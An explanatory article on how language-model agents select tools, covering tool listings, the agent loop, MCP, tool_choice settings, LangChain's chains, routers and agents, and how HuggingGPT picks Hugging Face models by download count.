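# How language-model agents choose tools, and how much of the choice developers keep

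## What happens when a language model chooses a tool?

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. By itself it cannot look up today's temperature, query a company's database or send an email. Developers usually get around this with tool use, also called function calling. They tell the model about some tools, and the model can output a request to run one. A tool here is a function, an API (an interface through which one program requests something from another) or another AI model. People tend to call the system an agent when the model decides, during a task, which tools to use and when to stop.

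The word "use" is slightly misleading, because the model only writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, the inputs that the tool needs. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model, called the runtime, builds the text that the model reads, executes the tool calls and returns the results. The runtime is ordinary code, part of which may sit on the provider's servers and part in the developer's own application.

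Developers can leave more or less of the choice to the model. A developer could write a program that sends every question containing the word "weather" to a weather service. A fixed sequence of steps like this is called a chain. Alternatively, the developer can show the model several tools and let it choose.

### One question, three tools

Suppose a developer builds an assistant with three tools, `get_weather`, `search_web` and `send_email`, and a user types "What is the weather in Tokyo?"

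The developer has written a listing for each tool: its name, its description and its parameters. Here is one for `get_weather` in JSON, a common text format for structured data, following the layout in Anthropic's *Define tools*:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one city. No forecasts.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
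        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, e.g. Lima, Peru"
      },
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The tool requires a location and accepts an optional unit, which must be one of two words. The listing doesn't include the code that fetches the weather, and the model never receives it. Before a result comes back, the model can't distinguish between two tools with the same listing, even if one returns live readings and the other returns last year's.

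A tool's name, description and parameters can conflict, which makes it hard to tell what the tool does. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of how OpenAI's coding agent works, includes an abbreviated list of the agent's tools. One has a name ending in `get-forecast`, the description "Get weather alerts for a US state", and two required parameters, latitude and longitude. The name and parameters suggest that the tool might work for Tokyo, but the description suggests that it covers only US states. The listing is just an illustration in a blog post, but a model given it would have to decide from those three clues alone.

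Next the runtime puts the listings, the developer's instructions and the user's question into one text, the prompt. Developers often don't see the finished version. Anthropic's servers build a special set of opening instructions out of the listings and whatever the developer has added, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same thing, with the listings in a syntax that the model met in training. For gpt-oss, a series of models that anyone can download and run, OpenAI publishes that syntax. The listings become type definitions of the kind that programmers write in the language TypeScript, with the descriptions as comments. In that style, and without the markers that separate its parts, the Tokyo prompt would look roughly like this:

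```
# Instructions
Answer briefly.

# Tools
// Current weather for one city. No forecasts.
type get_weather = (_: {
  // City and country, e.g. Lima, Peru
  location: string,
  unit?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit",
}) => any;

// Search the web and return the top results.
type search_web = (_: { query: string }) => any;

// Send an email from the user's account.
type send_email = (_: { to: string, body: string }) => any;

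What is the weather in Tokyo?
```

These three tools make up the candidate set, the tools whose listings the model can see when it makes a choice. The model now continues the text. It could write an ordinary answer, but suppose it writes a tool call. In the form that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents, the developer's application receives something like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
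  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "input": {"location": "Tokyo, Japan", "unit": "celsius"}
}
```

The weather lookup happens only when the runtime acts on the model's call. It reads the name and the input, finds the developer's function of that name and runs it, and the function contacts a weather service. If the model had written a call to `send_email`, the email would not have been sent yet, and the runtime could still refuse the call or check with the user first.

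The weather service returns "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy". The runtime labels this with the call's identifier, so the model can match the result to the request, and adds it to the conversation. Then it sends everything to the model again: the listings, the question, the call and the result. The model continues this text with "It is 15 °C and partly cloudy in Tokyo." That response contains no tool call, so the runtime shows it to the user and stops.

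If the service had been down, the runtime would have returned an error message instead of the temperature, and the model could have reported the error to the user. When the call itself is faulty, for example because the location is missing, Anthropic says Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before it apologizes.

### The loop, and the room it has

The agent loop is the cycle of writing a call, reading the result and deciding what to do next. It can be a few lines long in the developer's code. Anthropic describes it as a loop that continues while the model's response has the stop reason "tool_use". The Tokyo question takes one pass through the loop, but Bolin points out that a coding agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

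Each tool call makes the prompt longer, and the model's context window limits how long it can get. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words that the software represents as integers. Tool listings take up part of the window on every request, and OpenAI bills for them as input. Three short listings add little, but a catalogue of several hundred tools can add a lot. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the runtime replaces it with a shorter version, so the model may make later choices in a long task using a condensed version of the earlier results.

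Developers don't always run the loop themselves. Anthropic executes calls to a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the model may search, read and search again before the developer's application receives anything. If `search_web` were one of these tools, the developer would choose whether to enable it and would then usually receive the answer with a record of the searches.

### Five decisions

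"Choosing a tool" turns out to cover several decisions, and the same party does not make all of them:

1. Which tools are in the candidate set?
2. Should the model call any tool at all?
3. Which one?
4. With what arguments?
5. Once the result is in, should it continue or stop?

In the simplest case, the developer fixes the candidate set by writing the listings. Increasingly, other parties supply the listings through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. An outside party runs a server that offers tools to any compatible application. The application requests the server's listings with `tools/list` and asks it to run a tool with `tools/call`, as shown in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP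 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026.

With MCP, the developer might choose only the server, while the people who run it write the tool descriptions and can change the list of tools later. A server can also offer users different tools depending on their permissions. Developers have a financial reason to keep the set of tools the same during a conversation. Providers can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, and the tool listings sit near the beginning, so changing them mid-conversation loses the saving. OpenAI lets developers avoid this by leaving all the listings in the prompt and restricting which tools the model may call.

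By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls one when the request matches the tool's description and the answer isn't already in the conversation, and it answers directly when the question concerns stable knowledge. A question about today's weather in Tokyo clearly needs a tool, but a question about whether Tokyo is humid in August probably doesn't. Developers can add a line of instructions to make the model call tools more or less readily. They can also switch tool calls off with a setting, and for years they could use the same setting to force a call. OpenAI still documents the forcing options, but Anthropic is phasing them out. Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, among other recent models, return an error when a developer tries to force a call. Developers who want a weather lookup every time can still call the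 weather service in ordinary code and paste the result into the prompt.

`get_weather` and `search_web` could both answer the Tokyo question, and the model can tell them apart only by their listings. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. By that standard, the `get_weather` listing above is much too brief, omitting, among other things, when to use the tool instead of a web search. A model may also choose several tools at once, or the same tool several times. For example, a question about Tokyo and Osaka could produce two calls in a single response.

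A call can be well formed and still have the wrong arguments. Suppose the user had only typed "What's the weather?" The listing requires a location, which the user hasn't given. Anthropic warns that Claude may then guess one, such as New York. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a strict mode which guarantees that a call fits the listing's schema, but a guessed city fits the schema too. It is safer to have the model supply fewer arguments. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for values their code already has. If the application has the user's order number, the refund tool shouldn't have a parameter for it.

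The last decision is whether to continue, and either the model or the runtime can end the loop. The model ends it by writing a response with no tool call. The runtime can end it by not starting another iteration, and Anthropic's server-side loop pauses when it reaches a fixed number of iterations.

The user may also have some control. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The protocol does not prescribe how to ask the user.

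### How the name gets written, and a formula for it

Inside the model there is no separate component that inspects the tools and selects one. The network first turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text, with similar lists for pieces of similar meaning. (Software outside the model can use embeddings of whole passages to search a big catalogue for listings that resemble a request.) The network then passes these numbers through many layers. The list of numbers that represents the text so far, at a given layer and position, is a hidden state. From the final hidden state the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The name `get_weather` comes out in the same way as any other word, and if it consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, its probability is a product:

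$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(w_j \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

It is often convenient to skip the tokens and speak of the probability of a tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, a study of the tool descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers, do this. They treat each tool $t_i$ as a name, a description, a schema and an implementation. The model sees only the first three, which they write $\mathcal{M}_i$ and which correspond to the listing. Given a request $q$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the selected tool is

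$$t^* = \underset{t_i \in \mathcal{T}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(t_i \mid q, \mathcal{M}_i; \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available tools. In words, the model picks the tool with the highest probability given the request and the tool's listing.

The formula is fine as a first approximation, but it leaves out a good deal. For example, it always returns a tool. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.45 to answering a borderline question directly, 0.35 to calling `get_weather` and 0.20 to calling `search_web`. The formula selects `get_weather`, although the most likely outcome is no call. Wang and colleagues include a null choice, $\perp$, when they first define selection, and they count both missed calls and calls to the wrong tool as failures, but their formula omits the null choice.

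The formula also scores each tool by its own listing alone, whereas the model reads all the listings together, along with the instructions and any earlier results. Adding `search_web` to the prompt can change the probability of `get_weather`. A version that repairs both problems is

$$a^* = \underset{a \,\in\, \mathcal{T} \cup \{\perp\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(a \mid x, \mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_n; \theta)$$

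where $x$ is everything else in the prompt.

This formula simplifies the real process. Systems often draw each token at random in proportion to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one, so the same question can lead to different tools on different runs. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they call a tool, and the probabilities then depend on that reasoning too. The formula also covers only two of the five decisions, whether to call a tool and which one. It takes the candidate set as given and leaves out the arguments and what happens after the result.

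Wang and colleagues use $t^*$ for the tool that the model picks and, a few lines later, for the tool that would be best. These can differ, because models sometimes call the wrong tool. The probability in the formula measures how likely the model is to write a tool's name in a given context, which depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt. It doesn't measure how good the tool is, which the model can't observe directly.

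## Which choices does LangChain leave to the model?

Harrison Chase released LangChain, an open-source library for building applications around language models, in October 2022. Its documentation has long distinguished chains from agents. The developer fixes a chain's steps in code, while in an agent, according to LangChain's early guide *Concepts*, a language model decides which actions to take and in what order. As a rule of thumb, LangChain's *Agents* suggests chains when the developer knows the sequence of tools that any input will need, and agents when the number of calls depends on the input.

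In that guide's example, the developer gives GPT-3.5 three tools (add, multiply and exponentiate) and asks it to take 3 to the fifth power, multiply that by the sum of twelve and three, and square the result. The model makes four calls, which return 243, 15, 3,645 and 13,286,025. The developer didn't specify the order of the calls. A chain with the same four steps would also get the right answer, but it couldn't solve a problem that needed different steps.

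### How the early agents worked

Providers did not yet offer structured tool calls when LangChain started, so its early agents wrote their calls as plain text. Many used ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a format that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The prompt lists the tools and tells the model to label each line it writes. An agent for an online shop might produce this:

```
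Thought: I should look at the order before promising anything.
Action: look_up_order
Action Input: 4471
Observation: Kettle, $38, delivered 6 days ago
```

The model writes only the first three lines. Left alone, it would probably make up the observation too, so the runtime stops it there, runs the tool and pastes in the real result. The model then writes another thought, and the cycle repeats until it writes a line labelled "Final Answer".

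LangChain turned this text into objects that ordinary code could handle. A parser read the model's output and returned either an `AgentAction`, which held a tool's name and its input, or an `AgentFinish`, which held the final answer. The runtime, which LangChain called the agent executor, was then a short loop. In outline:

```
step = agent.next_step(task)
while step is an AgentAction:
    result = run(step)
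    step = agent.next_step(task, step, result)
return step
```

An `AgentAction` corresponds to one of the tools in the formula from the previous section, and an `AgentFinish` corresponds to the null choice $\perp$. Because the model wrote its choice in plain text, it could name a tool that didn't exist or write something the parser couldn't read. LangChain lists both among the problems the executor had to handle.

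### One refund, three designs

Suppose a customer writes to the shop: "The kettle from order 4471 leaks and I'd like my money back." The shop has functions that look up an order, track a parcel, issue a refund and send a reply. Its policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery.

As a chain, the process might have four steps:

1. A model extracts the order number from the message.
2. Code looks up the order and compares the delivery date with the policy.
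3. Code refunds the price if the order qualifies.
4. A model writes a reply that explains the outcome.

The model takes part in two of these steps but never chooses a tool. It influences the tools only through the order number, so if it misreads 4471 as 4417, the code will look up somebody else's order. The chain also runs the same steps whatever the customer wants. Someone who writes that a parcel hasn't arrived will get a refund decision, because no step tracks parcels.

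A router deals with this by sorting the messages first. A model reads the message and writes one of four labels, say "refund", "delivery", "product question" or "other", and the developer's code sends the message down the matching branch, which is a chain. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang give nearly the same example in Anthropic's essay *Building effective agents* (December 2024), where refund requests, technical support and general questions go to different prompts and tools. They note that a conventional classifier can do the sorting instead of a language model. Either way, a sorting mistake can at worst start the wrong branch. But some messages need two branches, such as one from a customer whose kettle leaks and whose mugs never arrived.

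In the agent version, the model gets the listings of all four functions, along with the policy and the message. If the message is only about the kettle, the model might well do what the chain does. If the message is about both the kettle and the mugs, the model could look up both orders, track the missing parcel, refund the kettle and explain everything in one reply. It could also refund the mugs while they are still in the post.

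LangChain points out that developers still define the agent's toolset and guidelines. They also write the functions, which lets them limit what the model can do. For example, if `issue_refund` accepts only an order number, and its code looks up the price and checks the 30-day limit, the model can't refund $380 for a $38 kettle.

The five decisions come out like this:

| Decision | Chain | Router | Agent |
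|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools are in the candidate set? | Developer; the model sees none | Developer, separately for each branch | Developer |
| Call any tool? | Developer | Model, through its choice of branch | Model |
| Which one? | Developer | Developer, within the branch that the model chose | Model |
| With what arguments? | Model extracts the order number, code supplies the rest | Same as the chain | Model, as far as the parameters allow |
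| Continue or stop? | Developer | Developer | Model, up to a limit |

### LangChain since version 1.0

LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, made `create_agent` the standard function for building agents. It replaced `create_react_agent`, and LangChain moved its older functionality into a separate package, `langchain-classic`. `create_agent` uses the usual agent loop, which runs until the model's reply contains no tool calls.

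The developer supplies a model, some tools and a set of instructions, and can then add middleware, code that LangChain runs at fixed points in the loop, such as just before a model call. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* documents more than twenty kinds. A shop with a dozen or so tools might use two of them:

```python
agent = create_agent(
    model="gpt-6.1-sol",
    tools=[look_up_order, track_parcel, issue_refund, ...],
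    middleware=[
        LLMToolSelectorMiddleware(
            model="gpt-5.4-mini",
            max_tools=3,
            always_include=["look_up_order"],
        ),
        ToolCallLimitMiddleware(tool_name="issue_refund", run_limit=1),
    ],
)
```

The tool selector shows a second model, here a smaller and cheaper one, the names and descriptions of the tools and asks which are relevant to the request. The main model then sees at most three of those, plus `look_up_order`, which the developer has exempted from the limit. LangChain recommends this for agents with ten or more tools, most of them irrelevant to any single request. (Catalogues of hundreds of tools usually need search software.)

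With the selector in place, a model also makes part of the first decision. If the small model leaves out `issue_refund`, the main model can't issue a refund and may have no indication that the shop offers refunds. A changing shortlist can also cost money, because the developer loses the discount for prompts that begin the same way. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) puts that discount at 90%.

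Developers can also let a model choose the main model. A newer piece of middleware, still in beta, has a "decision model" read the customer's latest message and pick one of several models, using criteria the developer has written. The shop could send simple lookups to a cheap model and disputes to an expensive one.

The same company makes LangGraph for developers who want to write out the paths themselves. An early overview, LangChain's *LangGraph.js*, describes adding cycles as LangGraph's main use. Agents need cycles because they have to go back to the model after every tool result, and LangChain's older notation for chains suited processes that only move forward.

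A LangGraph program consists of nodes, which are functions that do some work, and edges, which determine the node that runs next. It also has a state, the shared data that the nodes read and update. A normal edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge calls a routing function that the developer has written. The connections in the refund router would include these:

```python
graph.add_edge(START, "classify")
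graph.add_conditional_edges("classify", pick_branch)
graph.add_edge("refund", END)
graph.add_edge("delivery", END)
```

Here `pick_branch` reads the model's label and returns the name of a node. It could also return two names, and LangChain would then run both nodes in parallel, which would suit the customer with the leaking kettle and the missing mugs. Or it could ignore the label and choose a node by the price of the order. A node can be a simple function, a single model call or, as LangChain notes, a whole agent with its own tools. The shop could therefore keep refunds in a chain and send everything labelled "other" to an agent.

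`create_agent` also builds a graph of this kind. One node calls the model, another runs the tools, and the program repeats the loop if the model's latest reply contains a tool call. As graphs, the three designs differ mainly in what their edges depend on. A chain's edges are fixed, a router's depend on which label the model picks from the developer's list, and an agent's depend on whether the model's reply contains a tool call.

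### Forbidding, allowing and forcing a call

Developers can also restrict the choice for a single model call, without changing the design. The setting for this is usually called `tool_choice`. In the notation of the previous section, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available tools and $\perp$ means no call, the setting determines which options the model has:

- `none` leaves only $\perp$, so the model has to answer in words.
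- `auto`, the default when the developer supplies tools, leaves $\mathcal{T} \cup \{\perp\}$.
- `any` leaves $\mathcal{T}$. The model must call something but can choose what. OpenAI's name for this is `required`.
- Naming a tool leaves only that tool, and the model just fills in the arguments.

LangChain standardized the two options for forcing a tool call, so the same code works with any provider whose models support them. A forced call may not suit the request. In an example from LangChain, a model that must use a multiplication tool calls it even when the request needs no multiplication. An agent loop usually ends when the model responds without calling a tool, so forcing a call on every pass removes that exit.

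Anthropic's implementation shows why forced tool calls fit poorly with newer models. Anthropic forces a call by filling in the beginning of the model's reply, so that the model can only continue it as a tool call. The model therefore can't write anything first, even an explanation that the user asked for. A forced call would also skip any reasoning, which is the reason Claude Fable 5.1 rejects forced calls, according to LiteLLM, a company whose software passes requests on to many providers. Forced calls that had worked on Fable 5 began to fail on 5.1.

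Anthropic suggests leaving the setting on `auto` and asking for the tool in the prompt. An example in *定义工具*, the Chinese edition of its guide to defining tools, follows the user's question with a sentence telling Claude to use `get_weather`. That will usually work, but on `auto` the model can decline.

Developers can also limit how long the loop runs. By default, LangChain stops a `create_agent` loop after 9,999 steps. Calling the model and running the tools count as separate steps, so the default allows roughly 5,000 rounds, or somewhat fewer if middleware adds steps. A runaway agent could still incur a large bill before reaching that limit, and LangChain advises developers to set a lower one in production.

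Middleware can set finer limits, such as the `run_limit=1` in the shop's code, which allows one refund attempt per customer message. If the model tries a second refund, LangChain by default blocks the call, returns an error message and lets the model decide when to stop. The developer can have LangChain end the run instead. The count resets with each new message, so a customer who writes back could trigger another refund unless the developer sets `thread_limit`, which limits calls across the whole conversation.

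### How much control should developers hand over?

*Building effective agents* uses the word "workflow" for systems in which code written in advance directs the models and tools, and it reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Chains and routers are both workflows. The line between the two is less clean than it sounds, because one of the essay's workflows has a central model that breaks up a task and assigns the parts to other models. There, the model decides what the subtasks are. (HuggingGPT, which the next section covers, works in a similar way.)

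Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest solution that works, which for many applications is a single model call with some retrieved documents and a few examples. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable and consistent, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound.

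Errors could compound quickly over many steps. As a rough estimate, if each step succeeds with probability $p$ and a single failure ruins the task, then $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$, ten steps succeed 82% of the time and fifty steps only 36%. Real agents should do better, since they can read an error message and try again. But they don't notice every mistake, and some mistakes, such as refunding the wrong customer, produce no error message.

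Fixed paths are also easier to test. The shop's router has four branches, and the developer can put sample messages through each one. An agent with four tools that makes between one and six calls, one at a time, has 5,460 possible sequences of tools, not counting differences in their arguments. Very few will ever occur, but the developer doesn't know which. Anthropic recommends testing agents extensively in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage.

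The essay can be read as supporting either routing or agents for refunds. It uses refund requests as an example for routing, but an appendix calls customer support a natural fit for agents, partly because software can issue refunds and partly because a shop can measure whether it has resolved the customer's problem. The essay also says that several companies were confident enough in their support agents to charge only for successful resolutions.

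Chase (2025) argued in *How to think about agent frameworks* that developers need not choose between workflows and agents. Nearly all the systems his company saw in production, he wrote, combined the two. He was replying to an OpenAI guide which argued that explicit graphs become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic and complex. He agreed that a system becomes less predictable as the model takes over more of it, but he thought the hard part was giving the model the right information at each step. Agents often fail, he wrote, because that information is missing or wrong. A workflow helps because the developer decides exactly what data goes where.

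Chase also wrote that LangChain's original agent class, which took a model, a prompt and some tools, hadn't given developers enough control. Six months later, LangChain 1.0 made `create_agent` the standard, and it takes the same three inputs. This only partly reversed his position, because he had accepted such shortcuts as long as developers could get at the layer underneath, and `create_agent` runs on LangGraph and lets middleware change what the model sees. Still, the simple loop became the default, with the explicit graph reserved for cases where the loop isn't enough.

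Chase expected better models to manage with the simple loop, without explicit paths, mainly on tasks that were well represented in their training data. He thought this was already happening with coding but doubted it would happen with most business tasks, such as customer support, which Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten all handle differently. He was writing in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

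A year later, *Agent Harness Design*, by Lance Martin of Anthropic, argued for leaving more choices to the model. Martin uses "harness" for the software around a model, including the loop, the tools and the guardrails. He argues that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date. In one of Anthropic's agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so the developers added code that cleared the window. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the code was no longer needed.

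By default, every tool result goes back into the model's prompt in full. Martin also reports that when Anthropic instead let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. This result comes from a company that sells access to models, just as the case for explicit graphs comes from a company that makes a graph library, but a 16-point gain from giving the model one more decision is hard to dismiss on those grounds.

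The implications for refunds are less clear. A search agent that opens a useless page can open another, but a shop that pays a refund by mistake may never get the money back. The code that Anthropic deleted was also a workaround for a weakness in one model. The 30-day rule in the refund chain is the shop's policy, and would still be the policy if the model were perfect. By contrast, the router's four labels are probably a workaround for a model that the developer didn't trust to handle a mixed message, and a better model might make them unnecessary.

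Martin himself makes a similar exception for actions that are hard to reverse, for which he recommends dedicated tools. If a model does everything through a general tool that runs commands, the harness receives only a string of text for each action and can't easily tell a harmless command from a dangerous one. A dedicated tool has named arguments that code can check, log or hold until a user confirms. Following this advice, the shop would keep `issue_refund` as a separate tool with the 30-day check inside it, even if the model decides everything before the call.

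## How does HuggingGPT choose among other models, and how does it differ from LangChain?

HuggingGPT is a research system from 2023 in which ChatGPT acts as the controller, the language model that plans a task and assigns parts of it to other AI models. ChatGPT at the time could read and write only text, and Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) wanted it to handle pictures, sound and video too. They used models from Hugging Face, the model-sharing website that gave the system its name, because it already hosted models for many such jobs, along with descriptions that a language model could read.

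### The four stages

The first stage is planning. The controller receives the user's request, a list of the 24 types of task that HuggingGPT supports, and a few worked examples. It then writes a complete plan as a JSON list. In one of the paper's examples, a user supplies a picture and asks for a description of it and a count of the objects in it. The controller planned three tasks, which in HuggingGPT's format look roughly like this:

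```json
[
  {"task": "image-classification", "id": 0, "dep": [-1],
   "args": {"image": "photo.jpg"}},
  {"task": "image-to-text", "id": 1, "dep": [-1],
   "args": {"image": "photo.jpg"}},
  {"task": "object-detection", "id": 2, "dep": [-1],
   "args": {"image": "photo.jpg"}}
]
```

The `dep` field lists the tasks that have to finish first, and -1 means there are none. Suppose a user wants a new picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a child in an existing photo. Task 0 detects the pose and task 1 draws the picture, so task 1 has a `dep` of 0. No model has detected the pose yet when the controller writes the plan, so the controller uses a placeholder that points to the output of task 0.

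In the second stage, HuggingGPT selects a model for each task. For the photo, it selected an image classifier from Google, the captioning model `vit-gpt2-image-captioning`, and Facebook's object detector `detr-resnet-101`.

In the third stage, execution, ordinary code runs the selected models and replaces each placeholder with the real result. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. In the last stage, the controller reads the request, the plan, the selected models and their results, and writes an answer for the user.

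### How HuggingGPT selects a model

It would be easy to assume that ChatGPT looked through Hugging Face and picked the best model for each task. In fact it saw only a handful of models, and code had already chosen those. For each task in the plan:

1. Code discards every model that isn't for the right type of task.
2. Code ranks the remaining models by their number of downloads on Hugging Face.
3. Code keeps the top $K$.
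4. The controller reads the descriptions of those $K$ models and writes the name of one, with a reason.

The first three steps are there because the descriptions wouldn't all fit in the prompt. (The version of GPT-3.5 that HuggingGPT used could handle 4,096 tokens.) In the notation of the earlier sections, if $k$ is the type of task, the candidate set is

$$\mathcal{C}_k = \text{the } K \text{ most downloaded models in } \{m : \text{type}(m) = k\}$$

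and the controller's pick is

$$m^* = \underset{m \,\in\, \mathcal{C}_k}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(m \mid x, \mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_K; \theta)$$

where $x$ is the request and the task, and $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_K$ are the descriptions.

This time the formula correctly omits the null choice $\perp$, because the prompt tells the controller to select one model from the list. The prompt provides no option for rejecting them all if none suits the task.

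The user's request affects the candidate set only through the type of task. Someone who wants to count cells under a microscope and someone who wants to count cars both need object detection, so the controller gets the same $K$ detectors for both. A specialist cell detector with few downloads would not be among them.

The controller didn't always choose the model. If only one candidate was available, the code used it without querying the controller. Translation and summarization tasks went directly to ChatGPT.

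Shen and colleagues defend the ranking in a footnote, suggesting that downloads reflect a model's popularity and quality to some extent. Popularity may also have influenced the last step. In another of their examples, the reason given to the user for choosing the detector is that it "has the highest number of downloads", although a model's stated reason for a choice isn't always the real one.

### Do downloads indicate quality?

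Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 language models from Hugging Face to learn whether users had found the best models or had just settled on the famous ones. By then the site hosted over two million models, and 0.0015% of them accounted for 95% of all downloads. The researchers compared only models descended from the same original, so that every model in a comparison needed the same computing power to run.

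Every model family contained "hidden gems", models outside the top 1% by downloads that beat all the popular ones. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the popular model solved 83.2% of a set of school math problems and a rarely downloaded one solved 96.0%. In the Mistral-7B family, the corresponding scores were 40.6% and 80.7%.

The same data show that ranking models by downloads, as HuggingGPT does, still has some value. On a broad mix of tests, a Llama model picked at random scored 60.1% on average, the best popular model 71.3%, and the best model of all 74.7%. Choosing the best popular model therefore achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over a random pick. For the two Qwen families the figure was around 90% or higher, and for Mistral a little under half. Many uploads are poor or broken, and ranking by downloads filters them out with little effort. It does worst when a user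 needs a specialist model, which is what HuggingGPT was designed to find.

Downloads also measure other things. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) examined 30 days of Hugging Face data on text-generation models and found that the most downloaded ones tended to be small. Presumably more people can afford to run them.

A larger $K$ might not have helped much, because the controller can evaluate a model only from its description. According to Kahana and colleagues, over 90% of the hidden gems had no documentation of their performance on the tasks they were good at. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 Hugging Face models, found that popular models have longer descriptions with more code examples. This is a correlation, and some developers may have improved their descriptions only after their models became popular, but either way, a controller that reads descriptions will tend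 to have more information about the models that a ranking by downloads would have favored anyway.

The alternative is to test the candidates. Kahana and colleagues ask every model a few questions, drop all but 100 models, and spend the rest of the budget on telling the good ones apart. The surviving models all get the same questions, so none looks good just because its questions were easy. The method usually picked one of the best few models with an average of 50 questions per model, which would be 25,000 questions for a family of 500. A developer could reasonably run that test once, but HuggingGPT couldn't run it every time a user sends a photo.

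### What the 2023 experiments found

The results that Shen and colleagues reported are mainly of historical interest now, since the models they tested are more than three years old.

Most of the experiments in the HuggingGPT paper tested planning. The researchers gathered 3,497 requests and treated GPT-4's plans as the correct answers. A plan counted as correct if it had the right types of task, regardless of their arguments. On requests that needed a single task, GPT-3.5's plans matched GPT-4's 52.62% of the time, compared with 6.48% for Alpaca-7b and 23.86% for Vicuna-7b, two small open models. GPT-3.5's accuracy on single tasks rose from 43.31% to 52.83% when the examples in the prompt covered ten types of task instead of two. Adding more than about four examples made little further difference.

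GPT-4's plans weren't very reliable as an answer key, at least for complicated requests. Human experts wrote plans for 46 of these requests. GPT-4 matched the experts on 41.36% of the sequential requests, where each task follows from the one before, and on 58.33% of the graph requests, where tasks can branch and join. GPT-3.5 scored 18.18% and 20.83%. Each kind had fewer than 25 requests, so a single request changes a score by over four points. A plan can also work even if it differs from the expert's.

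Three experts judged HuggingGPT as a whole on 130 requests, with GPT-3.5 as the controller. Its pass rate was 91.22% for planning and 93.89% for model selection, but its final answers satisfied only 63.08% of the requests. At first sight, many of the failures seem to have happened after those two stages.

The paper's appendix defines "passing" to mean only that the plan or the selected model can run. For example, a plan to translate a photo's caption into French would pass even if the user had asked for a count of the sheep. The experts also scored "rationality", which is whether the plan and the selected models made sense for the request. Those scores were lower, at 78.47% for planning and 84.29% for selection. If the two were independent, both would be sensible about 66% of the time, which is close to the 63.08% success rate. This rough calculation suggests that most of the failures began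 with a plan or a selection that ran without error but didn't fit the request.

There is much less evidence on selection than on planning. It consists of those two percentages, for one controller on 130 requests. The experts judged whether a selected model was reasonable, but nobody ran the other candidates to see if one would have done better. Shen and colleagues also didn't compare the controller's picks with simply taking the most downloaded model each time. It's therefore unclear whether using the language model improved the choice in the second stage, which is the part of HuggingGPT that people tend to remember.

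### The same photo in LangChain

Suppose a developer wants a LangChain agent to do the same job of describing a photo and counting the objects in it. She writes two tools, `caption_image` and `detect_objects`, and chooses the model each one runs herself, after reading a few pages on Hugging Face. She may pick the same captioner and detector that HuggingGPT did, but her agent has no information about other detectors.

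Say the photo shows an airport, like one in the HuggingGPT paper. The agent calls `caption_image` and gets back "a large jetliner sitting on top of an airport tarmac". It reads this, calls `detect_objects`, and gets a list of two planes, two buses, two trucks and two people. Then it writes that the photo shows an airport with eight objects, and the loop ends. A current model might request both tools at once. (It could also just look at the photo, as many language models now can, and skip the tools.)

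HuggingGPT would probably give the same answer as the LangChain agent, but the two systems divide the decisions differently. In HuggingGPT, the controller writes the whole plan before any model processes the photo, and download counts and the controller determine which detector to use. The LangChain agent decides what to do as it goes, using models the developer picked in advance.

LangChain is a toolkit, however, and a developer can build either design with it. The *autonomous_agents* part of LangChain's experimental package includes a version of HuggingGPT alongside AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two agents from 2023 that decide on one task at a time. This version of HuggingGPT keeps the planning, execution and response stages but has no separate stage for selecting a model. The developer passes in a list of tools, and the planner assigns them.

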